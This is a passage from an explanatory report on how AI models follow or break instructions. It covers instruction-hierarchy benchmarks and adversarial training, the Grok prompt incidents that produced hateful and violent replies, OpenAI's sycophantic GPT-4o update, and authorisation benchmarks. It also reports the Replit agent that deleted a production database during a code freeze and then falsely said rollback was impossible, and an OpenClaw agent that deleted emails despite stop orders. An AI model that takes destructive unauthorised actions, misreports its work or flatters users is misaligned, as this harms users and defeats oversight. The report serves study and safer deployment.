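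At least part of the difference between these figures and IH-Benchmark's 84.6 per cent comes from the tests rather than from better models. GPT-4o obeyed the system prompt in 40.8 per cent of Geng and colleagues' conflicts but in 85.7 per cent of IH-Benchmark's, so the newer test is clearly easier in some respects. It includes rules about topics and tools as well as format, and many of its system prompts already contain firmer wording.

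A fairer comparison uses two models on the same test. On IH-Benchmark, GPT-4o broke the system prompt's rules in 14.3 per cent of conflicts with the user, and GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning in 1.7 per cent. In tool conflicts, the failure rate fell from 38.3 to 2.8 per cent. The best models have improved a great deal, but many cheaper and open-weight ones still fail often. The 13 open-weight configurations passed an average of only 55.5 per cent of the tool conflicts.

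### Training a model to rank instructions

Much of this improvement probably comes from training models on conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes one such method. OpenAI ranks instructions in the order system, developer, user, tool. It reserves the system level for its own rules and gives the company building the product the developer level.

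Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the ranking an exact definition. Start with the set of all possible replies, B(0), and work down from the highest-ranking instruction. If C(i) is the set of replies that satisfy instruction i, then

B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i), if any replies remain

B(i) = B(i−1), otherwise

The symbol ∩ means the replies that belong to both sets. Each instruction narrows the choice of replies. If an instruction would leave none, the model should ignore it.

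In an example from OpenAI, a developer tells a model acting as a mathematics tutor to help without giving away the answer, and the user asks for only the solution to x² + 2x + 1 = 0. The model should follow the developer's instruction and offer a hint, such as how to factorise the equation.

OpenAI teaches this by reinforcement learning. Three problems can spoil the training:

- *The instruction is too hard.* A model may fail a complicated task even though it ranked the instructions correctly. IH-Challenge therefore uses simple rules, such as answering only "Yes" or "No".
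- *The grader makes mistakes.* Some conflicts are matters of opinion, and a model may learn to exploit the errors of another model that grades it. In IH-Challenge, a short script checks each reply against the higher-ranking rule.
- *The model finds a shortcut.* It could protect a secret password by refusing every question about passwords. Some tasks therefore contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure.

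OpenAI fixes in advance the higher-ranking rule and the script that checks replies against it, but a second model, the attacker, writes the conflicting message during training. The attacker tries a message on the current version of the model being trained, uses the script to check the reply, and revises the message within a fixed number of attempts. The model being trained then answers the final message several times, and the software adjusts it towards the replies that passed. As that model improves, the attacker has to find harder conflicts.

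When OpenAI applied this method to GPT-5 Mini, average compliance across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Compliance also rose in conversations quite unlike the training tasks, from 83 to 95 per cent in conflicts between developers and users. It stayed at 86 per cent in conflicts between system and developer messages.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bonuses for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 per cent against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. When the researchers trained another model to attack the finished one, the attacking model's success rate gradually rose.

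The training made GPT-5 Mini slightly worse in ordinary use. It gave a better reply than o1, an older OpenAI model, in 66 per cent of conversations, down from 71 per cent before the training. Its score for how well its style suits users fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its results on science and mathematics questions stayed about the same.

Another experiment shows why the harmless requests were necessary. Without them, average compliance was slightly higher, at 95.7 per cent, but a measure of helpfulness in safety tests fell from 77.3 to 61.3 per cent. A company that judged the training by compliance alone would have chosen the less helpful model.

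Related methods have also had success. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, trains models to reason about the rank of each instruction before replying, and reports a gain of about 20 percentage points when instructions conflict. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) uses pairs of text-processing instructions that a program can carry out. The program produces the reply to each instruction, so the training needs no model to write or judge the examples.

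### How models represent instruction rank

Some researchers have looked inside models to find out why they follow the wrong instruction. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 41 pairs of conflicting instructions about format, language and style. Every model followed the instructions at least 94 per cent of the time when there was no conflict. When the instructions conflicted, the rate of following the system prompt ranged from 10 to 96 per cent.

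The researchers then put both instructions in the user's message to measure the effect of the system role. Gemma 4 31B followed an instruction 45 percentage points more often when it came from the system prompt. Llama 3.1 8B followed it 29 points less often, so a developer using that model would have done better to put the instruction in the user's message.

One possible reason Llama usually follows the user is that it doesn't detect the conflict at all. To test this, the researchers recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, just before the reply began. After they had balanced the two outcomes, a simple classifier trained on these numbers predicted which instruction Llama would follow with 97 per cent accuracy. A classifier given only the type of conflict, its direction and the style of the wording reached 80 per cent. Llama's activations therefore contain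 information about the outcome that these features don't provide.

The researchers also changed the outcome by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations, a technique called steering. On four of the conflicts, this raised the share of coherent replies that obeyed the system prompt from 13.2 to 53.0 per cent. But adding the pattern that best separated the two outcomes raised the share to only 15.6 per cent. Being able to predict a model's choice from its activations therefore does not guarantee being able to control it.

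Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, had already found that the early layers of the same Llama model carry a signal of which option it will choose. The patterns for conflicts between system and user differed from those for social cues, such as a claim that most professionals prefer one option. Zeng tried to strengthen the system prompt with a pattern taken from the social cues, which Llama follows much more readily. The model became more responsive to instructions from any role.

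Neither study gives developers a reliable method of control. The steering experiments used one small, old model and simple format rules, and nobody yet knows whether the same patterns hold when the system prompt and the user conflict over something like a medical warning.

### The arithmetic of many rules

A real system prompt usually contains several rules. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 5.1 checkable rules in prompts that people had written for public chatbots. A model that follows each rule almost every time may still often break at least one.

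Suppose a system prompt has 20 rules, and the model keeps each of them in 98 per cent of replies. If the failures are independent, so that breaking one rule makes breaking another no more or less likely, the chance of keeping all 20 is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

One reply in three would break at least one of the 20 rules. To follow all of them in 90 per cent of replies, the model would have to follow each one about 99.5 per cent of the time.

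The result changes if failures are not independent. If the model broke all 20 rules whenever it broke one, it would keep every rule in 98 per cent of replies. If it never broke two rules in the same reply, it would keep every rule in 60 per cent of replies, because the 20 failure rates of 2 per cent would add up to 40 per cent. The result for independent failures is much closer to the lower figure.

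Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured whether models tend to break rules together. She gave 15 models between 1 and 12 rules at a time, such as avoiding a word or writing a set number of sentences, and checked every reply with a program. The average correlation between two rules' failures was 0.067, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means the rules always fail together. The strongest correlations were between rules that depend on the same feature of the reply. For example, a reply with the wrong number of sentences fails every rule that involves counting sentences.

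Independence is therefore a reasonable first approximation, but small correlations add up over 20 rules. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard formula for linked failures, a correlation of 0.067 between every pair of rules would raise the chance of keeping all 20 from 67 to about 77 per cent.

A more serious problem is the assumption that the 98 per cent stays fixed. Vasileva found that each additional rule lowered the average compliance rate per rule to about 92 per cent of its previous level. Claude Opus 4.7 declined most slowly, keeping about 98 per cent of its previous rate with each added rule. Even so, if it followed a rule 98 per cent of the time when that was the only rule, it would follow the same rule only 76 per cent of the time when it was one of twelve. A developer who tests each rule separately and multiplies the results will therefore overestimate how often the model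 follows all of them.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) shows the same thing with longer lists. Eliav asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules and counted the replies that satisfied every rule. If failures were independent and each rule's compliance rate stayed the same, doubling the number of rules would square the share of perfect replies. The table compares that prediction with the results, each based on 160 replies.

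| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules, predicted | 20 rules, actual | 40 rules, predicted | 40 rules, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 88.0% | 75.0% | 77.4% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 84.5% | 82.5% | 71.3% | 31.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 72.3% | 59.4% | 52.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 52.6% | 45.0% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 34.6% | 35.0% | 12.0% | 9.4% |

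At 20 rules, the prediction is roughly right for Gemini and Qwen 27B but too high for the others. At 40, it is far too high for the three best models, and by 80, almost no replies from any model were perfect. Every list included the same five rules about length and structure, and the extra rules only required or banned particular words. Those five therefore made up a smaller share of the longer lists, which makes the sharp fall in perfect replies more striking.

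With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message improved compliance in two of the five models, reduced it in two and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. When nobody contradicts the rules, putting them in the system prompt therefore does not guarantee better compliance.

Models have become better at following long lists of rules since early 2025. Mu and colleagues added between 1 and 20 rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game, each requiring certain words under certain conditions. The users didn't contradict the rules or try to trick the model, but all five models' pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew. The models Eliav tested followed all 20 rules in 35 to 82.5 per cent of replies, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

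Rules can also conflict with each other. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that such conflicts explain an important part of the decline. For example, a model may easily follow a rule to be brief or a rule to mention every delivery option, but have trouble following both at once. Elder and colleagues built a tool that scores these conflicts so that developers can find them before adding another rule.

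Vasileva also tried asking the models for a plan before the reply, which made no consistent difference. Letting a model correct its work, or accepting the best of five attempts, allowed it to handle only one or two more rules. The type of rule mattered more. Even when the list of rules was long, models avoided a forbidden word quite reliably, but they lost track of rules that required counting or a particular structure. Software can count sentences or check a format after the model replies, which would free the system prompt for rules that only the model can apply.

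Developers can't test every combination of rules, but testing some may be enough to predict performance on the rest. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that a simple statistical model predicted performance from the number of instructions with an error of about 10 per cent, even for combinations that weren't used to fit it. For general writing tasks, about 500 test cases were enough to fit the model.

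These tests apply every rule to every reply, so they demand more of a model than most products do. A shop's prompt may have 20 rules, but a question about a broken kettle might involve only three of them, such as those on refunds, tone and personal data. If the assistant follows each rule 98 per cent of the time, it would keep all three in 94 per cent of replies. The other 17 rules may still lower that 98 per cent by their presence in the prompt, so the shop should measure compliance with the full prompt and remove any rule it doesn't need.

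## Grok's system prompt changes of 2025

Laboratory tests measure how often models break their instructions, but a model can also cause trouble by following them. This happened twice in 2025 with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI. Grok has an account on the social network X, where it replies publicly to users who tag it. A change to that account's system prompt can affect every reply it writes.

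xAI had a warning in February, when users noticed that Grok's prompt told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an xAI employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, and said that the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. He said "the system is working as it should". But according to Newsday (2025), the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation, so only outsiders reviewed the edit, after it had taken effect.

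### May: an edit that bypassed review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone at xAI changed the prompt again. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called this an "unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company did not give the wording of the change or name the person responsible.

Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that a South African court has rejected. Most of these users had asked about other things, such as baseball, video games or the streaming service Max. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. When users complained that a reply was off topic, Grok would apologise and then return to the subject of South Africa.

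Golbeck noticed that Grok's replies kept making nearly identical points, which is unusual for a chatbot, and concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the answer. If xAI's account is right, an instruction in the system prompt was enough to produce the repetition. Grok had become more consistent and was apparently obeying its system prompt, but it had stopped answering people's questions.

xAI fixed the problem the same day and explained it late on 15 May. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and to add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review. It also promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

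On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this may have been a side effect of instructions to distrust mainstream accounts. The prompt xAI published that day told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". xAI did not confirm the connection, but a model could easily apply that instruction to settled history as well as to the news.

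### July: retired instructions return

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over that weekend xAI added a line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it updated some of the code behind the X account. xAI later said, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), that this update had unexpectedly brought back "deprecated" (retired) instructions.

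The next day Grok called itself "MechaHitler", praised Hitler and mocked a user's Jewish surname. It also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into another user's house and assaulting him. Some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove parts of a system one at a time to see which removal stops the behaviour. They identified three instructions:

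- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already says.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok prioritise engaging the user over its "core values" and reinforce any views already in the thread, including hate speech. None of the lines mentions Jews, Hitler or violence. A shop could easily put the second and third lines in its own system prompt to make its assistant sound friendlier.

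Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Users' posts rank below the system prompt in the instruction hierarchy, but Grok's system prompt included an instruction to match the tone of those posts. Training a model to rank instructions correctly would not prevent it from imitating users in this case, because that is what following the system prompt requires.

NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), published before xAI's explanation, traced the behaviour to the line about politically incorrect claims added that weekend. The timing fits xAI's explanation better, since that line was in place before the code update and the outburst came after it, on 8 July. xAI deleted the line, but its published edits, which Neumann and colleagues reproduce, show that it added a similar one on 12 July. xAI is unlikely to have done so if its tests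 had pointed to the original line as the cause. But its statement gives no figures for the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the old and new instructions acted together.

Some critics blamed the model's training instead. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that toxic output was unsurprising from models that first learn from unfiltered online text. In an August letter to members of Congress, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, said the company had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. She also said other services using the same model were unaffected, according to Jewish Insider, which obtained the letter.

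These explanations are compatible. A prompt makes some replies more likely, but the model's training determines which replies it can produce and how readily it produces them. With different training, a model given the same three lines might only have been cheeky.

### Failures of review and of prediction

In May, someone bypassed the review process. A second person reading the edit would probably have stopped it, since it told a general chatbot to give a set answer on a political topic. The edit's effects were also hard to predict. Golbeck thought a mistake by the edit's author made the answer come up far more often than intended.

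xAI did not describe the July change as unauthorised. It called the update "unintended", and the engineers who made it apparently didn't know that it would restore the old instructions. Even if a reviewer had seen those instructions, they might have approved them, because the danger only becomes obvious when the model reads them together with an extremist thread. Finding that out requires running the model.

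In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025), members of both houses of Congress, asked whether xAI had followed its normal testing process for the 4 July release and whether tests before the May or July updates had shown any sign of antisemitism. In the August letter, which answered a different group of lawmakers, Lim said that xAI runs "extensive evaluations" before any update and called the failure a bug that "deviated sharply" from the company's processes. This suggests that the code change skipped some of those evaluations, perhaps because engineers did not think of it as a prompt change.

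xAI was soon editing again. Its new model, Grok 4, was searching the web when users asked for its surname and coming back with "Hitler", and it was looking up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. On 15 July, as Willison (2025) records, xAI added a line requiring "independent analysis" rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another new line told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Each repair was itself a prompt change that could have had effects nobody expected.

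### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering model

OpenAI had dealt with a different kind of failure in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, too sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The model's training caused the fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

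OpenAI did review this update. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive user feedback, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

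The prompt edit could take effect before the slower replacement was finished. But the model's training still favoured flattery, and the new instructions could counteract that tendency but not remove it. Restoring the earlier model removed the cause. In xAI's July case, by contrast, the model had not changed, and deleting the prompt text could remove the trigger.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. The company concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch" after it had treated the April update as fairly subtle and not announced it in advance.

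### Changing a prompt safely

Most of the methods software engineers use to control changes to code also work for prompts. Suppose the shop wants to add "Match the customer's tone" to its assistant's system prompt.

1. The developer proposes the edit in a version control system, which records every change, its author and its date. The same record should cover the code that assembles the prompt, because that was how the old instructions returned in July.
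2. A second person reviews the edit, and the release software rejects any change without that approval. A rule that people can bypass is not enough, since xAI already had a review process in May.
3. The developer runs a fixed set of test conversations with the old prompt and the new one, several times each because replies vary. The tests should use the complete text that reaches the model and include subjects that the edit doesn't mention. A few questions about baseball would probably have exposed Grok's May edit. The July instructions needed tests with hostile threads, and the shop needs tests with abusive customers.
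4. The shop releases the new prompt to a small share of customers. With 10,000 conversations a day, a 1 per cent release covers 100 of them. A fault that affects one conversation in 20 will almost certainly appear on the first day, but one that affects one in 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing.
5. Staff monitor the replies and keep the previous version ready to restore. They have to choose what to measure with care, because a customer who has just been promised a refund will probably click thumbs-up. The shop should count the promises as well as the ratings.
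6. The developer pins the assistant to one exact model version and repeats the tests before moving to another. A product name may not identify a fixed model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year without changing its name.

In an emergency there may be no time for all six steps. The safest quick repair is usually to restore the last approved combination of prompt and model, which the team has already tested. Adding a new line to the prompt may help, as it did for OpenAI, but the new combination will be untested.

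### What a published prompt reveals

Publishing a prompt lets outsiders look for instructions that the company should not have added. Users found the line protecting Musk and Trump this way in February. In a survey of 109 people, Neumann and colleagues found overwhelming support for more openness about system prompts. Most developers still keep theirs confidential, partly to protect their methods and to make attacks harder.

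However, the published prompt may differ from the one in use. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about offending politically correct people and did not find it. xAI had promised in May to publish its prompts, but in July the published versions lacked this line, which the company later blamed. Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use, instead of updating the public copy by hand.

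A published prompt also doesn't show the other ways a company can change a model's behaviour. In April 2025 tests, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected further training or adjustments to the output probabilities. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about such controls.

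Even with a complete and accurate prompt, a reader can't tell how the model will respond to it. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 research papers and found contradictory claims about what system prompts can achieve. Some studies report that stating values explicitly reduces unsafe replies, while others find that models remain unsafe for some uses despite explicit safety instructions.

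Governments have nevertheless begun to treat prompts as something they can inspect and regulate. The review examines two examples, the US executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Regulating prompts this way depends on prompts showing what developers intend and on models following them. *Prompt Governance?* warns that this approach can give regulators a "false sense of control".

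A regulator who read Grok's published prompt in July 2025 would have seen an incomplete text. Even with all three lines that were later removed, the regulator would have found no mention of what Grok went on to post. To judge a system, a regulator would also need a record of the exact prompt and model in use at the time, and the results of testing them together.

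## Agents that broke standing instructions

Grok's failures in 2025 produced offensive text. An agent that breaks its instructions can do more lasting damage, because it can also run commands, change files and send messages. In two incidents, in July 2025 and February 2026, agents deleted users' data after the users had told them to change nothing without approval.

### Replit: a code freeze that existed only in writing

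Replit is an online service where people build software by describing what they want to an agent, which writes and runs the code. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, the community for software businesses that he founded. After nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. SaaStr lost 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, by its own account.

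Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was to make no changes. He had repeated his instructions many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. According to Fortune (2025), he had also told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

The agent still had direct access to the production database. Replit apps used a single database for testing and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The freeze was only a message in the conversation, and SaaStr says that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a true freeze.

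The agent ran database queries that returned nothing, then commands that destroyed the data. It told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version because it had "destroyed all database versions". The claim was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, already described a rollback that included database changes.

The published accounts explain why a wrong command could reach live data, but not why the model chose those commands. Replit concentrated on the access to live data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Within days Replit began giving each app separate development and production databases. It also improved its rollback system, gave the agent access to that system's documentation, and started work on a planning mode in which the agent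 can discuss code but not change it. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze.

### What the agent's confession is worth

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote "This was a catastrophic failure on my part". In another reply, quoted by Tom's Hardware, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". It also rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100.

These replies are weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The model generated them like any other text, by choosing likely tokens to follow the conversation. By then, the conversation included a deleted database, a broken instruction and an angry user, so an apology was a likely continuation. The word "panicked" fits the way people write about such mistakes, but it doesn't show that anything like panic happened in the model.

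An agent's account of what it did deserves more trust than its account of why. Its input normally includes the commands it has run, so it can look them up, but not the calculations that led the model to choose them.

The false statement about the rollback is another reason for doubt. SaaStr describes it as an attempt at concealment, but also says the agent couldn't read the rollback documentation. A confident wrong guess would have looked the same. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statements instead of relying on them.

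Engineers could find better evidence through ablations like those xAI ran on Grok's prompt. For instance, they could remove only the empty query results from the input that preceded the deletion, rerun it many times, and see whether the deletions stopped. NDTV reports that Masad promised an investigation into exactly what had happened.

### OpenClaw: an agent told to wait

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where her job is to make AI systems behave as people intend. She was running OpenClaw, an agent program, on a Mac mini at home. For weeks it had worked well at sorting a small test inbox.

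In February 2026, Meta's safety director gave an OpenClaw agent access to her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The task required only reading, but the agent could also delete emails.

The agent began deleting hundreds of emails. Yue sent messages from her phone, including "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", which HackerNoon reproduces. None of them worked, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down every process the agent was using.

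Yue blamed compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's input. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she believes the agent lost her instruction in the process. But she wasn't certain. Before the incident she had deleted lines telling the agent to "be proactive" from its settings files, and she wondered whether she had missed one. Both explanations could be right, because a leftover line would have had more influence once her instruction was gone.

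The agent later apologised and admitted that it had violated her instructions. The apology doesn't show whether compaction had removed the instructions, since Yue's complaints could have told the agent which rule it had broken. The agent also wrote that it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory, requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. A saved rule may last longer than a chat message if the software loads it again each time, but, like the original instruction, it can't prevent the agent from deleting email if the model doesn't follow it.

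Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". Yue had sensibly tested the agent for weeks, but on a small inbox that apparently never triggered the step she thinks caused the failure.

### How compaction can remove an instruction

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. Suppose the limit is 200,000 tokens and an email averages 400. A test inbox of 50 emails uses 20,000 tokens, so the whole conversation fits, including a 20-token instruction to wait for approval. An inbox of 500 emails would fill the window by itself.

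As the conversation nears the limit, the agent software typically asks a model to summarise the earlier part, then replaces the original text with the summary. The summary might read: "The user wants to tidy their inbox. 300 emails identified for deletion so far." This is accurate but leaves out the condition that the agent must wait.

The model now receives an unfinished task and a list of emails to delete, so deleting them is a natural next step. The input no longer contains the instruction, so even a perfectly obedient model could make this mistake, and training it to rank instructions correctly wouldn't help.

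Developers can reduce the risk by putting standing rules in the system prompt, which agent software usually sends in full each time it calls the model. They can also have the software add the rules back after every compaction. To test this, they can set the token limit very low, run a long task and check that the text reaching the model still contains each rule.

### Rules that lose their effect over a conversation

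A model may also stop following a rule that is still in its input. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in 240 scripted conversations of four to eight turns. The user added, changed and withdrew simple rules, such as a word limit or a ban on a word, and a program checked the replies. The share of current rules that the model followed fell from 89 per cent at the first turn to 65 per cent at the eighth.

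These conversations fit easily into the model's input, so compaction didn't cause the decline. But time wasn't the only difference between early and late turns. The first turn introduced only one or two rules, while later turns could have three, and the model also had to keep track of which rules the user had changed or withdrawn.

Varshney and Yadav tried asking the model to write down the current rules before each reply, but average compliance fell from 79 to 59 per cent. The model's list of rules was completely correct only 0.3 per cent of the time.

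After training, the model listed the rules correctly in 92 per cent of turns when the types of rule were familiar, but it applied withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before. That rate fell below its starting point only after further training on examples of this mistake. An agent that can state a rule, for example in an apology, may therefore still break it.

More capable models can sustain longer conversations. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in conversations where the user kept changing the topic and the rules. Each conversation continued until the model failed three turns in a row.

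| Model | Average turns before the end | Turns with every rule followed | Average share of turns fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 44.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 3.9 | 39.4% |

No model could score 100 per cent in the last column, because each conversation had to end with three failures. The models' performance fell most sharply around the fourth and eleventh turns, so a developer who tested only three turns would have missed both drops. All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may last for more turns. An agent may take hundreds of steps on a single task, far more than either study measured.

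### AuthorizationBench: how often agents exceed their permission

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents do things their users haven't permitted. Their test, AuthorizationBench, appeared in October 2026 and has 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and healthcare. The researchers built 44 of the tasks from real cases in which an agent exceeded its permission, then added 242 variations.

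Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and one or more actions that would go beyond the user's permission. In one example, a user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent completes the task by finding the right fix, but it exceeds its permission by posting some of the user's sensitive code on the forum.

The tasks run in a sandbox of simulated services, where mistakes do no harm. The agent can take the unauthorised action but never needs to in order to finish the task. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses requests to go beyond the instruction, but doesn't offer warnings.

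Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort. They ran every model in three agent frameworks, which are software that connects a model to its tools. Across the 24 configurations, agents took an unauthorised action in 1,315 of 6,864 runs (19.2 per cent).

The lowest rate was 10.5 per cent, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6 per cent, for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's framework. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort. It appeared to help GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 16.2 to 19.6 per cent.

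Agents exceeded their permission about as often in completed runs (19.1 per cent) as in the rest (19.7 per cent). Across the 24 configurations, the correlation between the completion rate and the rate of unauthorised actions was 0.00. A company therefore cannot tell whether its agent exceeded its permission by checking only whether it finished the job.

Ordinary circumstances led to more unauthorised actions than attacks did. The researchers compared 87 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair included malicious text containing an order to take the action or false permission for it. The other included benign pressure, such as a vague request or a shortcut that was easier than the proper procedure. The rate of unauthorised actions was 17.6 per cent with malicious text and 23.5 per cent with benign pressure. One possible reason is that developers train models to resist planted instructions, which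 convenient shortcuts don't resemble.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing the task exceeded their permission in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for agents that didn't ask. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area. But asking may not have caused the lower rate, because agents might ask more often when the limits of their permission are easier to notice, and those limits would also be easier to respect.

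The agent also has to ask before it acts. In 214 of the 313 runs that included both a question and an unauthorised action, the agent asked nothing until after the first such action. The simulated user also replied immediately and always refused requests that went too far, whereas a real person who receives many such questions might start approving them without reading them.

Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration, for 720 combinations of agent and task. The agent exceeded its permission at least once in 24.3 per cent of these combinations. If each run had carried an independent 19.2 per cent risk, the figure would have been about 47 per cent. This suggests that each agent tended to exceed its permission on the same tasks each time.

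Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the runs. A human reviewer agreed with it about unauthorised actions in 97 of 100 cases. The tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

### Why 19 per cent is not an everyday rate

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its permission on one of them, but their results don't support this prediction for ordinary use. They based their test tasks on known failures and designed each one to pressure the agent to exceed the user's permission, and 118 of the 286 tasks contain malicious text.

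As with conflicts between users and system prompts, how often an agent exceeds its permission in everyday use depends on how often it faces such pressures, which the study doesn't measure. If 20 tasks in 1,000 involved pressures like those in the test, and the agent stayed within its permission on all the others, it would exceed its permission on about four tasks in 1,000.

The test may also miss some problems. It counts only the unauthorised actions that the researchers listed in advance. It also limits each run to about five minutes and 35 steps, so it wouldn't detect an instruction that disappears after hours of work. The results are more useful for comparing configurations, or for finding which situations cause trouble, than for predicting how often a product will fail.

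### Coding agents that do more than the user asked

Five months earlier, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had studied the same problem in programming in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They ran four agent products through 500 scenarios, about 7,500 runs in all. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of some live passwords. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five files when running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

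The researchers also tested Claude Code on 76 hand-picked scenarios, with and without a short statement of what the user permitted. Removing the statement raised the rate of unauthorised actions from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent with the model GLM 4.6, and from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent with Sonnet 4.6.

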